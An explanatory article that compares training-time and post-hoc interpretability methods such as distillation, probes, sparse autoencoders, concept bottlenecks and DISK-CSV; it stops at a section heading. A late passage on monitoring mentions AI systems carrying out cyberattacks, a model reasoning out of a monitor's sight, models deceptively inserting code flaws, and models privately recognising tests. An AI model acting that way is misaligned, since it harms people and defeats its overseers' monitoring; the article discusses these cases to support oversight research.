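# Extracting a neural network's knowledge into readable internal representations during training

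## What does it mean to extract a network's knowledge during training?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and training adjusts the numbers in those operations until most of the outputs are right. A trained network can be very accurate, but everything it has learned is stored in those numbers, which people cannot usefully read. Most work on this problem explains a network after training. A smaller body of work extracts knowledge during training, which means changing the training so that some of the network's knowledge takes a form a person can follow, such as a short decision tree, a layer of named concepts, or a network with few enough connections to trace by hand.

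### A small classifier

Consider a network that sorts emails into spam and not spam from two measurements, the number of links (x₁) and the number of words in capitals (x₂):

h₁ = max(0, 1.0·x₁ − 0.5·x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5·x₁ + 0.8·x₂)

z = 1.0·h₁ + 0.5·h₂ − 1.0

The constants are the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. (Strictly, the −1.0 at the end is a "bias", but the network learns it the same way.) The pair (h₁, h₂) is the *hidden state*, or internal representation, which the network computes between input and output. The score z is a *logit*, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a probability. An email with two links and one capitalized word gives the hidden state (1.5, 0), the logit 0.5 and a 62% probability of spam.

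Suppose the email is spam. The *loss* measures how wrong the network was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, here about 0.47. A fully confident correct answer would have a loss of zero. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A *gradient step* moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on h₁ goes from 1.0 to about 1.06, the weight on links inside h₁ goes from 1.0 to about 1.08, and the spam probability for the same email rises to 69%. Training repeats this over many examples, and nothing in the procedure favors weights that make sense to a person.

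Even this network is awkward to read. The unit h₁ measures links minus half the capitalized words, a quantity with no common name. Its individual weights don't mean much either, because doubling both weights going into h₁ and halving the weight coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. A patient reader can still work out a network with two hidden units, but most networks are far larger. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) give the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. They point out that a printout of all of this would be a complete explanation. It would also be useless, because a person needs a description short enough to grasp, in words that mean something to them.

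A hidden unit sometimes stands for one thing, but individual units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' inner workings. Many researchers therefore look instead for *features*, which are often directions in the space of hidden states, meaning particular mixtures of units. However, Barez and colleagues also cite recent evidence that the very wide layers inside language models are more readable than the narrower ones between them.

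### Knowledge distillation

Since a network's knowledge is hard to find in its weights, it may help to look for it elsewhere. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed thinking of this knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". On this view, the knowledge is not tied to any one set of weights, so a second model can acquire it by learning to give the same outputs. This process is called *knowledge distillation*, and the first model is called the teacher and the second the student.

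The teacher's outputs carry more information than the correct labels do. An image classifier that sees a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and such ratios show how the teacher generalizes. Ordinary training barely registers numbers that small. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities with a *temperature* T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

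Here zᵢ is the logit for class i. Suppose a teacher's logits for car, truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can now learn from all three probabilities.

The usual distillation loss has two parts:

L = a·T²·H(p, q at temperature T) + (1 − a)·H(y, q at temperature 1)

Here p stands for the teacher's softened probabilities, q for the student's, y for the correct label, and a for a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. H is cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ·log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they weighted the correct labels much less than the teacher's probabilities.

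The factor T² keeps that balance steady. The gradient of the first cross-entropy with respect to a student logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, and the logits average zero on each example, this is roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. Multiplying by T² cancels the 1/T² factor. By the same formula, distillation at high temperature amounts to pulling the student's logits toward the teacher's.

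Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their teacher, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors with ordinary training, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's outputs at T = 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. After they corrected one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

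Distillation moves knowledge from one model to another, but whether a person can read the result depends on what kind of model the student is. Hinton and colleagues wanted models that needed less computation to run, and their student still has over a million weights, which are hard to read in the same way as the teacher's. When the student is a decision tree or a short formula, its structure "*is* the interpretation", as Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. A recent example is *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), where the student is a network of logical operations.

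A readable student model reproduces the teacher network's answers but may reach them differently. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) therefore treat a distilled model's explanation as a hypothesis about why the network chose a label, and note that it gives no deep insight into the network's internal representation.

### Surrogates, probes and sparse autoencoders

Three other tools come up constantly in this field. Researchers normally apply all of them to a finished network.

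A *surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates a network's outputs, so that people can read it in the network's place. The best-known method, LIME, builds one for a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the input (such as a sentence with some words missing), records the network's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients show which words mattered, but they are valid only for inputs close to the original. Gambhir and colleagues warn that the user's choices about how to alter the input and what counts as close can change the explanation considerably. A global surrogate imitates the network on all inputs, which is harder for a small model. DeepRED converts a deep network into a decision tree that can imitate the network closely, but according to Gilpin and colleagues,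 the trees can grow quite large.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's hidden state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early example, uses a linear probe that computes softmax(Wh + b) from the hidden state h, and training changes only W and b. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in an easily accessible form, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also fail because it was poorly trained, so failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

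A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder first gives every feature on the list a score. A "top-k" step keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions that belong to the surviving features, each in proportion to its score:

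z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the hidden state, E and D are the encoder's and decoder's weights, and b is a learned offset. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction x̂. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, people or other models name each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

The rebuilt state differs from the original, and the difference can make the model's predictions worse. The largest autoencoder in that work had 16 million features and read hidden states of GPT-4, a large language model. When the researchers replaced the real hidden state with its reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Retraining an autoencoder can also produce different features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*,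 trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points. Of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. They traced most of this to a few enormous values that dominate the hidden states. When they removed that dominant direction before training, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, so part of the instability came from how the autoencoders fit the data.

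### When the knowledge comes out, and where it goes

Methods differ in whether they extract the knowledge during the network's training or after it. They also differ in where the knowledge ends up, which can be a separate readable model, a penalty that shapes a network, or the network's own path from input to output.

The timing matters because a network that has finished training cannot adapt to its explanation. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) distinguishes an explainer added after training, which leaves the predictions unchanged, from one trained jointly with the predictor, which influences what the predictor learns. That influence has lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others.

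| Where the knowledge ends up | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A separate readable model | DISK-CSV | Soft decision tree |
| A penalty that shapes a network | Tree regularization | e²KD |
| The network's own path | Concept bottleneck | B-cos language models |

"Internal representation" means something different in each row. In the top row, a person reads a separate model, and the network's hidden states stay as hard to read as before. DISK-CSV trains a small, readable text classifier alongside the black box. Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree learns from a network that has already been trained. It is "soft" because each fork sends an input down both branches with different probabilities. Its forks are readable but need not correspond to anything inside the network. LIME, probes and sparse autoencoders belong in the same cell as the soft decision tree, although probes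 and sparse autoencoders take hidden states as input and so describe something internal.

When training uses a penalty, nobody reads the hidden state directly. Tree regularization, which Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) include in *Toward Transparent AI*, pushes a network during training to behave like a decision tree. This makes the function the network computes easier to describe, although its hidden units remain unlabeled. In e²KD, a student network that is still in training learns from a teacher that has already been trained. The student's loss includes a term for how far its explanations, which are maps of the image regions that mattered, differ from the teacher's.

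The bottom row is the only one where the hidden state itself becomes readable. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which the prediction must pass, so the output depends on numbers that each have a label. A B-cos language model is made by replacing a pretrained model's standard operations with ones that favor weights that line up with the input, then training it further. For any given input, its whole computation reduces to a linear sum of contributions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also starts from a trained model and adjusts it to suit a sparse autoencoder. These last two cases don't fit neatly under the column heading, because adapting a model is itself a kind of training.

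### The same methods under different labels

Surveys classify distillation differently. Ras and colleagues make it one of three families of methods, alongside visualization and "intrinsic" methods, but define it as something done after training. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) also gives it its own category. Gambhir and colleagues count it as one of the two main classes of post-hoc technique, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also places global surrogates under post-hoc methods.

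"Intrinsic" also has no settled definition. Räuker and colleagues use it for methods that act during training. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The readable parts must lie on the path of computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck meets both definitions. Tree regularization meets the first but seems to fail the second, because the tree takes no part in the network's computation.

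Whether a method is called post-hoc or transparent by construction can even depend on which model's prediction people use. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) describes a method that fits a small linear model around each new case, guided by a black-box teacher. This is much like LIME, a standard post-hoc method, but the paper presents its method as transparent by construction because the linear model makes the prediction, whereas LIME's only explains another model's prediction. The linear model's coefficients are therefore the actual basis of the prediction, even if they describe the teacher poorly. On a data set of cars' fuel economy, the local models had a test error of 5.59, close to the teacher's 5.25 and about half the 10.81 of a single linear model for all cars.

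## How does this differ from explaining a finished network?

An error in a post-hoc explanation doesn't affect the network's outputs. When the readable part is built in, the network computes its output through that part, so changing it changes the output.

### The critical-path test

Gao and colleagues count a method as intrinsic only if the network uses the method's readable parts to compute its output. Suppose someone fits a decision tree to a finished spam filter and then deletes half of the tree's forks. The filter sorts emails exactly as before, so the tree fails the test. In a concept bottleneck, setting a concept score to zero changes what the next layer receives, so the bottleneck passes.

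Some models, such as hybrid concept bottlenecks, fall in between. A hybrid computes its prediction as y = f(c, z), where c is a list of named concept scores and z is a list of unlabeled numbers. This "side channel" carries information that the concepts miss, which helps preserve accuracy. Gao and colleagues still count hybrids as intrinsic, but acknowledge that a hybrid's explanation corresponds less closely to its computation.

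A model can therefore pass even if nearly all of its prediction comes through the side channel, as long as the concepts have some effect. The test also doesn't show whether anyone can predict the size of that effect, or whether the concepts have the right names.

### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a stricter definition that covers these gaps. They work at Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, a language model that makes its predictions partly through named concepts. Their definition concerns *attributions*, which are lists of numbers for how much each word or concept contributed to an output. It also concerns *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to the input or to a variable inside the model. A model is "inherently interpretable" for a given kind of attribution if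 its training produces five properties:

| Condition | What it requires | What provides it during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | A concept layer on the way to the output |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention | A concept layer whose contributions add up to the output |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | Practice on inputs with some words masked out |
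| Interpretation | The description of each variable is accurate | Text labeled with concepts, and a penalty for mismatches |
| Coverage | The explained variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, with the rest stated openly | Penalties that keep the unexplained part small |

Agreement has an exact form:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the change in a logit that someone observes after intervening and running the model again. Δ̂ℓ is the change they would have predicted from the attribution alone, and ξ is the largest error they will accept. For concepts, the attribution is a sum:

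ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ

Each φ is one concept's contribution to the logit, and the *residual* ρ is the part that no named concept accounts for.

Suppose a spam filter with a concept layer gives an email a score of 2 for "urgent tone" and a score of 1 for "mentions a deadline". The weights on these concepts are 1.5 and −0.5, and the residual is 0.3:

ℓ = 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) + 0.3 = 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8

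A logit of 2.8 corresponds to a 94% probability of spam. Urgent tone contributes 3.0, so setting its score to zero should lower the logit by 3.0. It does, to −0.2, a 45% probability of spam. The prediction is exactly right because the model computes the logit by adding up the same numbers listed in the explanation.

This guarantee covers changes to the score inside the model, with the other numbers held fixed. Rewriting the email in a calmer tone might also change the deadline score and the residual, so the logit could fall by a different amount.

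Now suppose someone fits the same formula, as a surrogate, to a finished network with no concept layer. In all the emails they have, the urgency score happens to be exactly twice the deadline score d. The network's output is 2.5d + 0.3, regardless of urgent tone. The surrogate matches the network on every one of these emails, because 1.5 × 2d − 0.5 × d = 2.5d. But it predicts that removing the urgent tone and keeping the deadline will lower the logit by 3.0, when the real change is zero. So a surrogate can have perfect fidelity on the available data and still be wrong about which features affect the network's output.

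Arithmetic alone can't establish the other conditions, even in the model with the concept layer. An urgency score of zero and a deadline score of 1 may never have occurred together in training. The logit would still fall by exactly 3.0, but −0.2 could be a poor prediction for such an email. Madsen and colleagues therefore limit valid changes to values that the model encountered, or that the developers deliberately tried out, during training. The score for urgent tone might also carry information about something else, such as the sender's age, a problem known as concept leakage. And if the residual were 2.5 and the concepts together contributed only 0.3, the sum would be just as exact, but the concepts would explain very little of it.

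Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under "causal faithfulness", meaning the explanation is right about what a variable does. They group interpretation and coverage under "semantic faithfulness", meaning the description fits the variable and the named variables account for enough of the prediction to be useful. They don't claim that the whole model is understandable. In the spam filter, the layers that compute the urgency score could be as hard to read as those of any other network.

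### How post-hoc methods can fail these conditions

Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods search for structure that ordinary training was not designed to produce. Each common method can work in a particular case, but nothing in the network's training guarantees that it will.

Probes can fail on agreement. In the finished network above, a probe for urgent tone would score perfectly by doubling the deadline score, even though urgent tone plays no part in that network's output. Madsen and colleagues also cite experiments in which probes accurately recovered linguistic information from randomized word representations, so a high score doesn't even show that the network learned the property. Some newer probing methods erase the information from the hidden state and check whether the output changes. Madsen and colleagues accept that these refinements prevent some false discoveries, but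 argue that they don't solve the problem.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as an input changes very slightly. People usually want to know what would happen if the input were absent, and the two can differ greatly. Take a small network that computes

f(x) = 3 − 3·max(0, 1 − x)

At x = 2, the output is 3 and the gradient is zero, because a tiny change in x doesn't affect the output. But setting x to 0 lowers the output to 0. A gradient-based explanation would therefore assign this input no importance, even though the whole output depends on it. Gradients give a good estimate of the effect of a large change only if the network is roughly linear over that range, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

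Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP avoid this problem because they remove a piece of the input and measure how the output changes. SHAP averages the effect of a piece over many combinations of the others. But if the method replaces a word with a blank or a random word, the network may never have been trained on such a sentence, and its output may be a reaction to the strange input. Training can make the same measurement valid. A model that learns by filling in masked words has processed the mask symbol millions of times, so it treats a mask as a sign that a word is missing.

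Sparse autoencoders take as input a hidden state that the model uses to compute its output, but their features belong to a second network that the model doesn't use. Madsen and colleagues argue that even a good reconstruction of the hidden state doesn't show that the features cause the output. They cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders with random components did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

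However, exact agreement is easier to get than this comparison suggests. In the last step of a typical language model, the logit for each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If you split the hidden state into several pieces plus a remainder, their contributions to the logit add up exactly, and subtracting one piece lowers the logit by exactly that piece's contribution. This is as true of random directions as it is of a sparse autoencoder's features, so the exact sum in a concept model is weak evidence that the model is readable. The case for building concepts in depends much more on whether their names are accurate and how much of the prediction they account for, which only experiments can settle.

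### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued against post-hoc explanation. Her argument applies most directly to surrogate models. If a simple surrogate always matched the black box, people could use the surrogate instead. If it doesn't always match, it is wrong about some cases, and the people who rely on it generally can't tell which. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a bank's lending model on 90% of applications. A rejected applicant who asks for the reason may be in the other 10%, and the surrogate would then explain a decision the bank didn't make. Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions should come from readable models in the first place. She also argued that such models are often about as accurate as black boxes on data with meaningful, well-organized variables.

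Rudin's argument is hard to answer where a readable model of similar accuracy exists, but it is weaker against explanations that were never meant to replace the network. For example, an experiment might show that one group of units in a language model carries the subject of a sentence to the place where the model chooses the verb. That fact would be true and useful even though it couldn't replace the model. No short formula or small tree can write essays or computer code, so the realistic alternative to a black-box language model is another very large network with some readable parts. Rudin's argument supports building in such parts, but it doesn't establish how much of the network they will cover.

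### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Many different networks can fit the same data equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Madsen and colleagues emphasize a consequence they call explanatory multiplicity, in which the explanations for two models with indistinguishable accuracy contradict each other on the same input.

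The spam example shows how this happens. As long as the urgency score is always twice the deadline score, all of these models give the same logit for every email:

| Weight on urgent tone | Weight on deadline | Contribution of urgent tone to the email above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

No test on ordinary emails can tell the models apart. But the explanation for why the filter blocked the email depends on which model the training happened to produce, and so does the result of acting on that explanation, for instance by rewriting emails to get past the filter.

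If two models compute their outputs differently, accurate explanations of them should differ, so the differences aren't necessarily a fault in the explanations. They are a problem for people who treat an explanation of one model as an explanation of the world, or who expect it to still hold after retraining. The instability of sparse autoencoders is a separate issue, in which different runs find different features in the same model.

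Madsen and colleagues respond by fixing the form of the explanation before training. Every model their procedure produces has the same list of concepts, the same way of representing a missing word, and the same kind of sum. This makes explanations easier to compare, since "urgent tone" refers to the same labels in every run, but the explanations can still disagree. All three models in the table use the same two concepts and the same kind of sum, but give urgent tone contributions of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.

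### The case for explaining finished networks

Researchers can intervene on a finished network as freely as on any other. In a typical experiment, they run the network on two inputs, copy the value of one component from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the component has a causal effect. The experiment tests the network directly, without a surrogate. Gao and colleagues agree that such experiments are more faithful than surrogates or probes, at least locally, but object that the findings are very fine-grained and hard to combine into an account of how the model behaves overall.

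A deeper defense of explaining finished networks is that readable explanations may already exist inside them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that networks often do well on examples outside their training data. To do this, a network must have learned regularities in that data, and its internal steps then amount to an explanation of how it gets from input to output. On this view, researchers can discover that explanation and can be right or wrong about it.

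Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards of faithfulness for explanations. An explanation is *behaviorally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's hidden states, layer by layer. The surrogate for the spam filter was behaviorally faithful on all the available emails, but its intermediate steps were wrong. A post-hoc explanation could in principle be explanatorily faithful without any change to the model's training.

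People might still be unable to understand such an account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people could understand it, and they argue that research into networks' mechanisms can't succeed if the conjecture is false. They cite cases where researchers found genuine algorithms inside networks, but note that a network may have memorized some answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb.

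This is the main factual disagreement with Madsen and colleagues, who hold that ordinary training gives hidden states no reason to be readable. Some recent evidence favors the opposite view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer once seemed to contain almost no understandable units. Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. The improvements were designed to help deep layers learn, and the readability was a side effect. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

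In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual units in language models are useful without further training. They chose units by looking at the passages that activated them most and at what they contributed to the model's output. These units detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at *steering*, which means changing a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its hidden state.

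These results complicate the critical-path test. A network's own units are on the path to the output by definition, and changing one changes what the next layer receives. If most of these units are also readable, an ordinary network comes close to passing the test without special training. It would still lack the guarantees about coverage and validity, and someone would have to check each unit's label after training.

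### Models already in use

Post-hoc methods also have a practical advantage, since they work on existing models, which a method that acts during training can't explain. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind says that even promising ways of using a model's internals during training would need considerable success before developers adopted them, because they require large changes to the standard training setup. They would also have to work better than simply improving the training data.

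The team no longer thinks useful work requires near-complete understanding. It describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak on completeness and precision. It therefore favors tasks that don't need a complete explanation. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into code, investigators want to know whether it did so as part of a deceptive plan or by mistake. That requires enough evidence about one incident, which is much less than a proof that the model is safe. Probes are also useful as monitors because they reuse numbers the model has already computed and so need very little extra computation.

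Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team reports that it has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms and now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors that read only a model's written reasoning may become less effective, because Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to them.

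Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools based on methods that translate hidden states into ordinary text, but Lindsey cautions that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate hidden states into text. The method uses two copies of the language model being explained. One copy receives a hidden state and writes a short text about it, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimizes the squared distance between the original and rebuilt hidden states and leaves the model under study unchanged.

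This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalize the writing copy for moving too far from its starting point. The rebuilt hidden states account for 30–40% of the variation in the originals after the training on summaries and 60–80% by the end, so some information is missing.

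The method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Translations of its hidden states repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker, well before the model wrote anything in the other language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. A fixed list of concepts might not have included this, but free text can describe things that nobody thought to list.

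Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a causal test. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the translation suggested that the model was going to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the translation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own hidden state. The edit worked about half the time, usually producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the text reflects something the model uses, but the match is much looser than in a concept layer, where it is exact.

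The translations also contain false details. For example, a translation of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighboring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check important findings by other methods. Some findings are hard to check. The translations sometimes suggest that a model has represented a situation as a test without saying so in its answer, and there is no independent record to compare them with. The researchers could only confirm that such signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

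### Where distillation belongs

The answer depends on which model people then use, as it did with the local linear models for cars' fuel economy. If a bank distills a black box into a small decision tree and makes its decisions with the tree, the tree passes the critical-path test. If the bank keeps making decisions with the black box and uses the tree to explain them, the tree is a surrogate, and Rudin's argument applies in full.

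Examining a student model shows how the student works, and it shows how the teacher works only as far as the two agree. Similar accuracy is a poor measure of agreement. In the handwriting experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher made 67 errors and the student made 74. The two might have disagreed on as few as 7 images or, if they never got the same image wrong, as many as 141. Researchers therefore need to compare the models' answers image by image.

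The two models could agree on every test example and still respond to different things, such as urgent tone in one and deadlines in the other. A stronger check is to alter the inputs and see whether both models' outputs change by the same amount. If they do, the student is a good guide to the teacher's behavior under those changes, though the teacher may still reach its outputs by different steps. If they don't, any improvement has to come from the student, because the teacher's training is finished, and a small tree may be too simple to match the teacher any more closely.

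## Can a readable model be trained alongside the black box?

If a black box and its readable student train at the same time, the black box can still change in ways that suit the student. *DISK-CSV* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2021) tried training the two together for text classification. The student learns one vector for each class while the black box learns to classify texts.

### The loss in DISK-CSV

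A neural text classifier begins by looking up an *embedding* for each word, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The black box processes the embeddings, arrives at a last hidden state h, and computes the class probabilities from it. DISK-CSV adds a vector v for each class, as long as an embedding (128 numbers in the experiments), and trains everything on one loss:

L = L_class + λ₁·[1 − cos(x̄, tanh v)] + λ₂·[1 − cos(h, tanh v)] − λ₃·D

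Here x̄ is the average of the text's word embeddings, and v is the vector of the class that the black box predicts. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The function tanh maps each number in v to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers choose the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃.

L_class is the black box's ordinary classification loss, and the only term that uses the correct labels. The λ₁ term turns each class vector toward the average embedding of the texts in that class. The student depends heavily on this term because it later classifies texts by comparing class vectors with average embeddings. When Babiker and colleagues removed the term, the student's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.88 to 0.04 on one data set.

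The λ₂ term turns the class vector toward the hidden state, which encodes what the black box has computed from the text. D is the sum of the squared distances between the class vectors. Because D is subtracted, training pushes the vectors apart so that the student can distinguish the classes.

Unlike the standard distillation loss, none of these terms compares the student's answers with the black box's. The student learns from the black box only through the hidden state, the predicted class and the embeddings they share. If the black box mistakes a bad review for a good one, the "good" vector moves toward that review. The student also influences the black box, because the same gradient steps adjust the embeddings and the layers that produce h.

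### A two-word review

After training, the student keeps only the embeddings and the class vectors. It averages the embeddings of a text and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the average. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions (and leave out tanh):

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Class "positive" | (1, 0) |
| Class "negative" | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| "great" | (2, 1) |
| "slow" | (−0.5, 0.5) |

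A review containing only "great" and "slow" has the average vector (0.75, 0.75). Its cosine similarity is 0.71 to "positive" and −0.14 to "negative", so the student classifies it as positive. During training, with a hidden state of (0.6, 0.8), the λ₁ bracket would be 0.29, the λ₂ bracket 0.40 and D 3.6. The two brackets would turn the positive vector up toward the review and the hidden state, while D would push it away from the negative vector, to the right and slightly down.

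To explain the prediction, Babiker and colleagues score each word by its cosine similarity to the class vector. These scores exaggerate how much "slow" counts against the review, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a word's embedding, which affects the average. "Great" scores 0.89 and "slow" scores −0.71, but they contribute 0.94 and −0.24 to the total of 0.71.

The exact contributions are easy to compute, and they show how simple the student is. The length of x̄ is the same for every class, so it can't affect which class the student picks. In effect, the student adds up one fixed number per word for each class. On a data set with 23,174 words and two classes, the student has 2,966,528 parameters, 97% as many as the transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) it came from. Yet its decisions depend on only 46,348 numbers, two for each word, which a person could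 look up in a table. The drawback is that the student ignores word order.

For a phrase, the student averages the embeddings of its words and takes the cosine similarity of that average. In the published scores for positive sentiment, "good" gets 0.76, "very good" 0.88 and "not good" −0.15. But some of the other scores can't come from this rule. "Cold" and "fever" both lean toward caring for the patient at home (0.17 and 0.93), but together they score −0.53, even though the average of two vectors that lean toward home care must also lean that way. Similarly, in the reported scores, adding "not" makes "good" negative and "sucks" positive, which no single embedding for "not" could do. The scores must come from more than one trained student or from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

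### Accuracy and the strength of the black boxes

Babiker and colleagues trained six kinds of network on four data sets. These were IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), AG News stories (four topics), DBpedia encyclopedia entries (15 categories) and HealthLink, a set of nurses' notes on calls to a Canadian health line (go to hospital or stay home). In all 24 combinations, the student was more accurate than the same network trained on its own. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, on two of the data sets:

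| Network | IMDB: alone | IMDB: with student | IMDB: student | HealthLink: alone | HealthLink: with student | HealthLink: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77.0 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| Bi-LSTM with attention | 79.7 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 72.1 |
| IndRNN | 77.6 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| Hierarchical attention | 79.2 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
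| LSTM | 74.5 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 60.1 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| GRU | 74.8 | 75.0 | 80.7 | 61.7 | 65.6 | 71.5 |

The student trained with the network in the "with student" columns, so that network is its teacher. The extra loss terms usually improved the black box slightly, and sometimes a lot. On DBpedia, the LSTM (a network that processes a text word by word) rose from 69% to 86%, and its student reached 93%. The LSTM's 17-point jump suggests that the original was poorly trained.

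The black boxes were generally weak. Babiker and colleagues say they weren't aiming for the best accuracy. They started from random embeddings, did no tuning on validation data, and limited the film reviews to 50 words and the HealthLink notes to 20. They did try several values for the λ weights, which may have given the student an advantage over a plain black box. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, got 79.4% on IMDB from an LSTM limited to 100 words. So the figures in the table are ordinary for small networks trained from scratch, but language models pretrained on large amounts of text get well over 90% on full reviews.

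The student's accuracy also depends little on its teacher. On HealthLink, the networks trained alone range from 60.1% to 68.1%, while the students all fall between 71.5% and 72.2%. This would be expected if the students learned mainly from the words in the training texts and got little from the black box. Training the same word-averaging classifier on the correct labels, with no black box, would help test this. Babiker and colleagues don't report that experiment, or results without the λ₂ term, the one that draws on the hidden state.

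### Tests of the student's explanations

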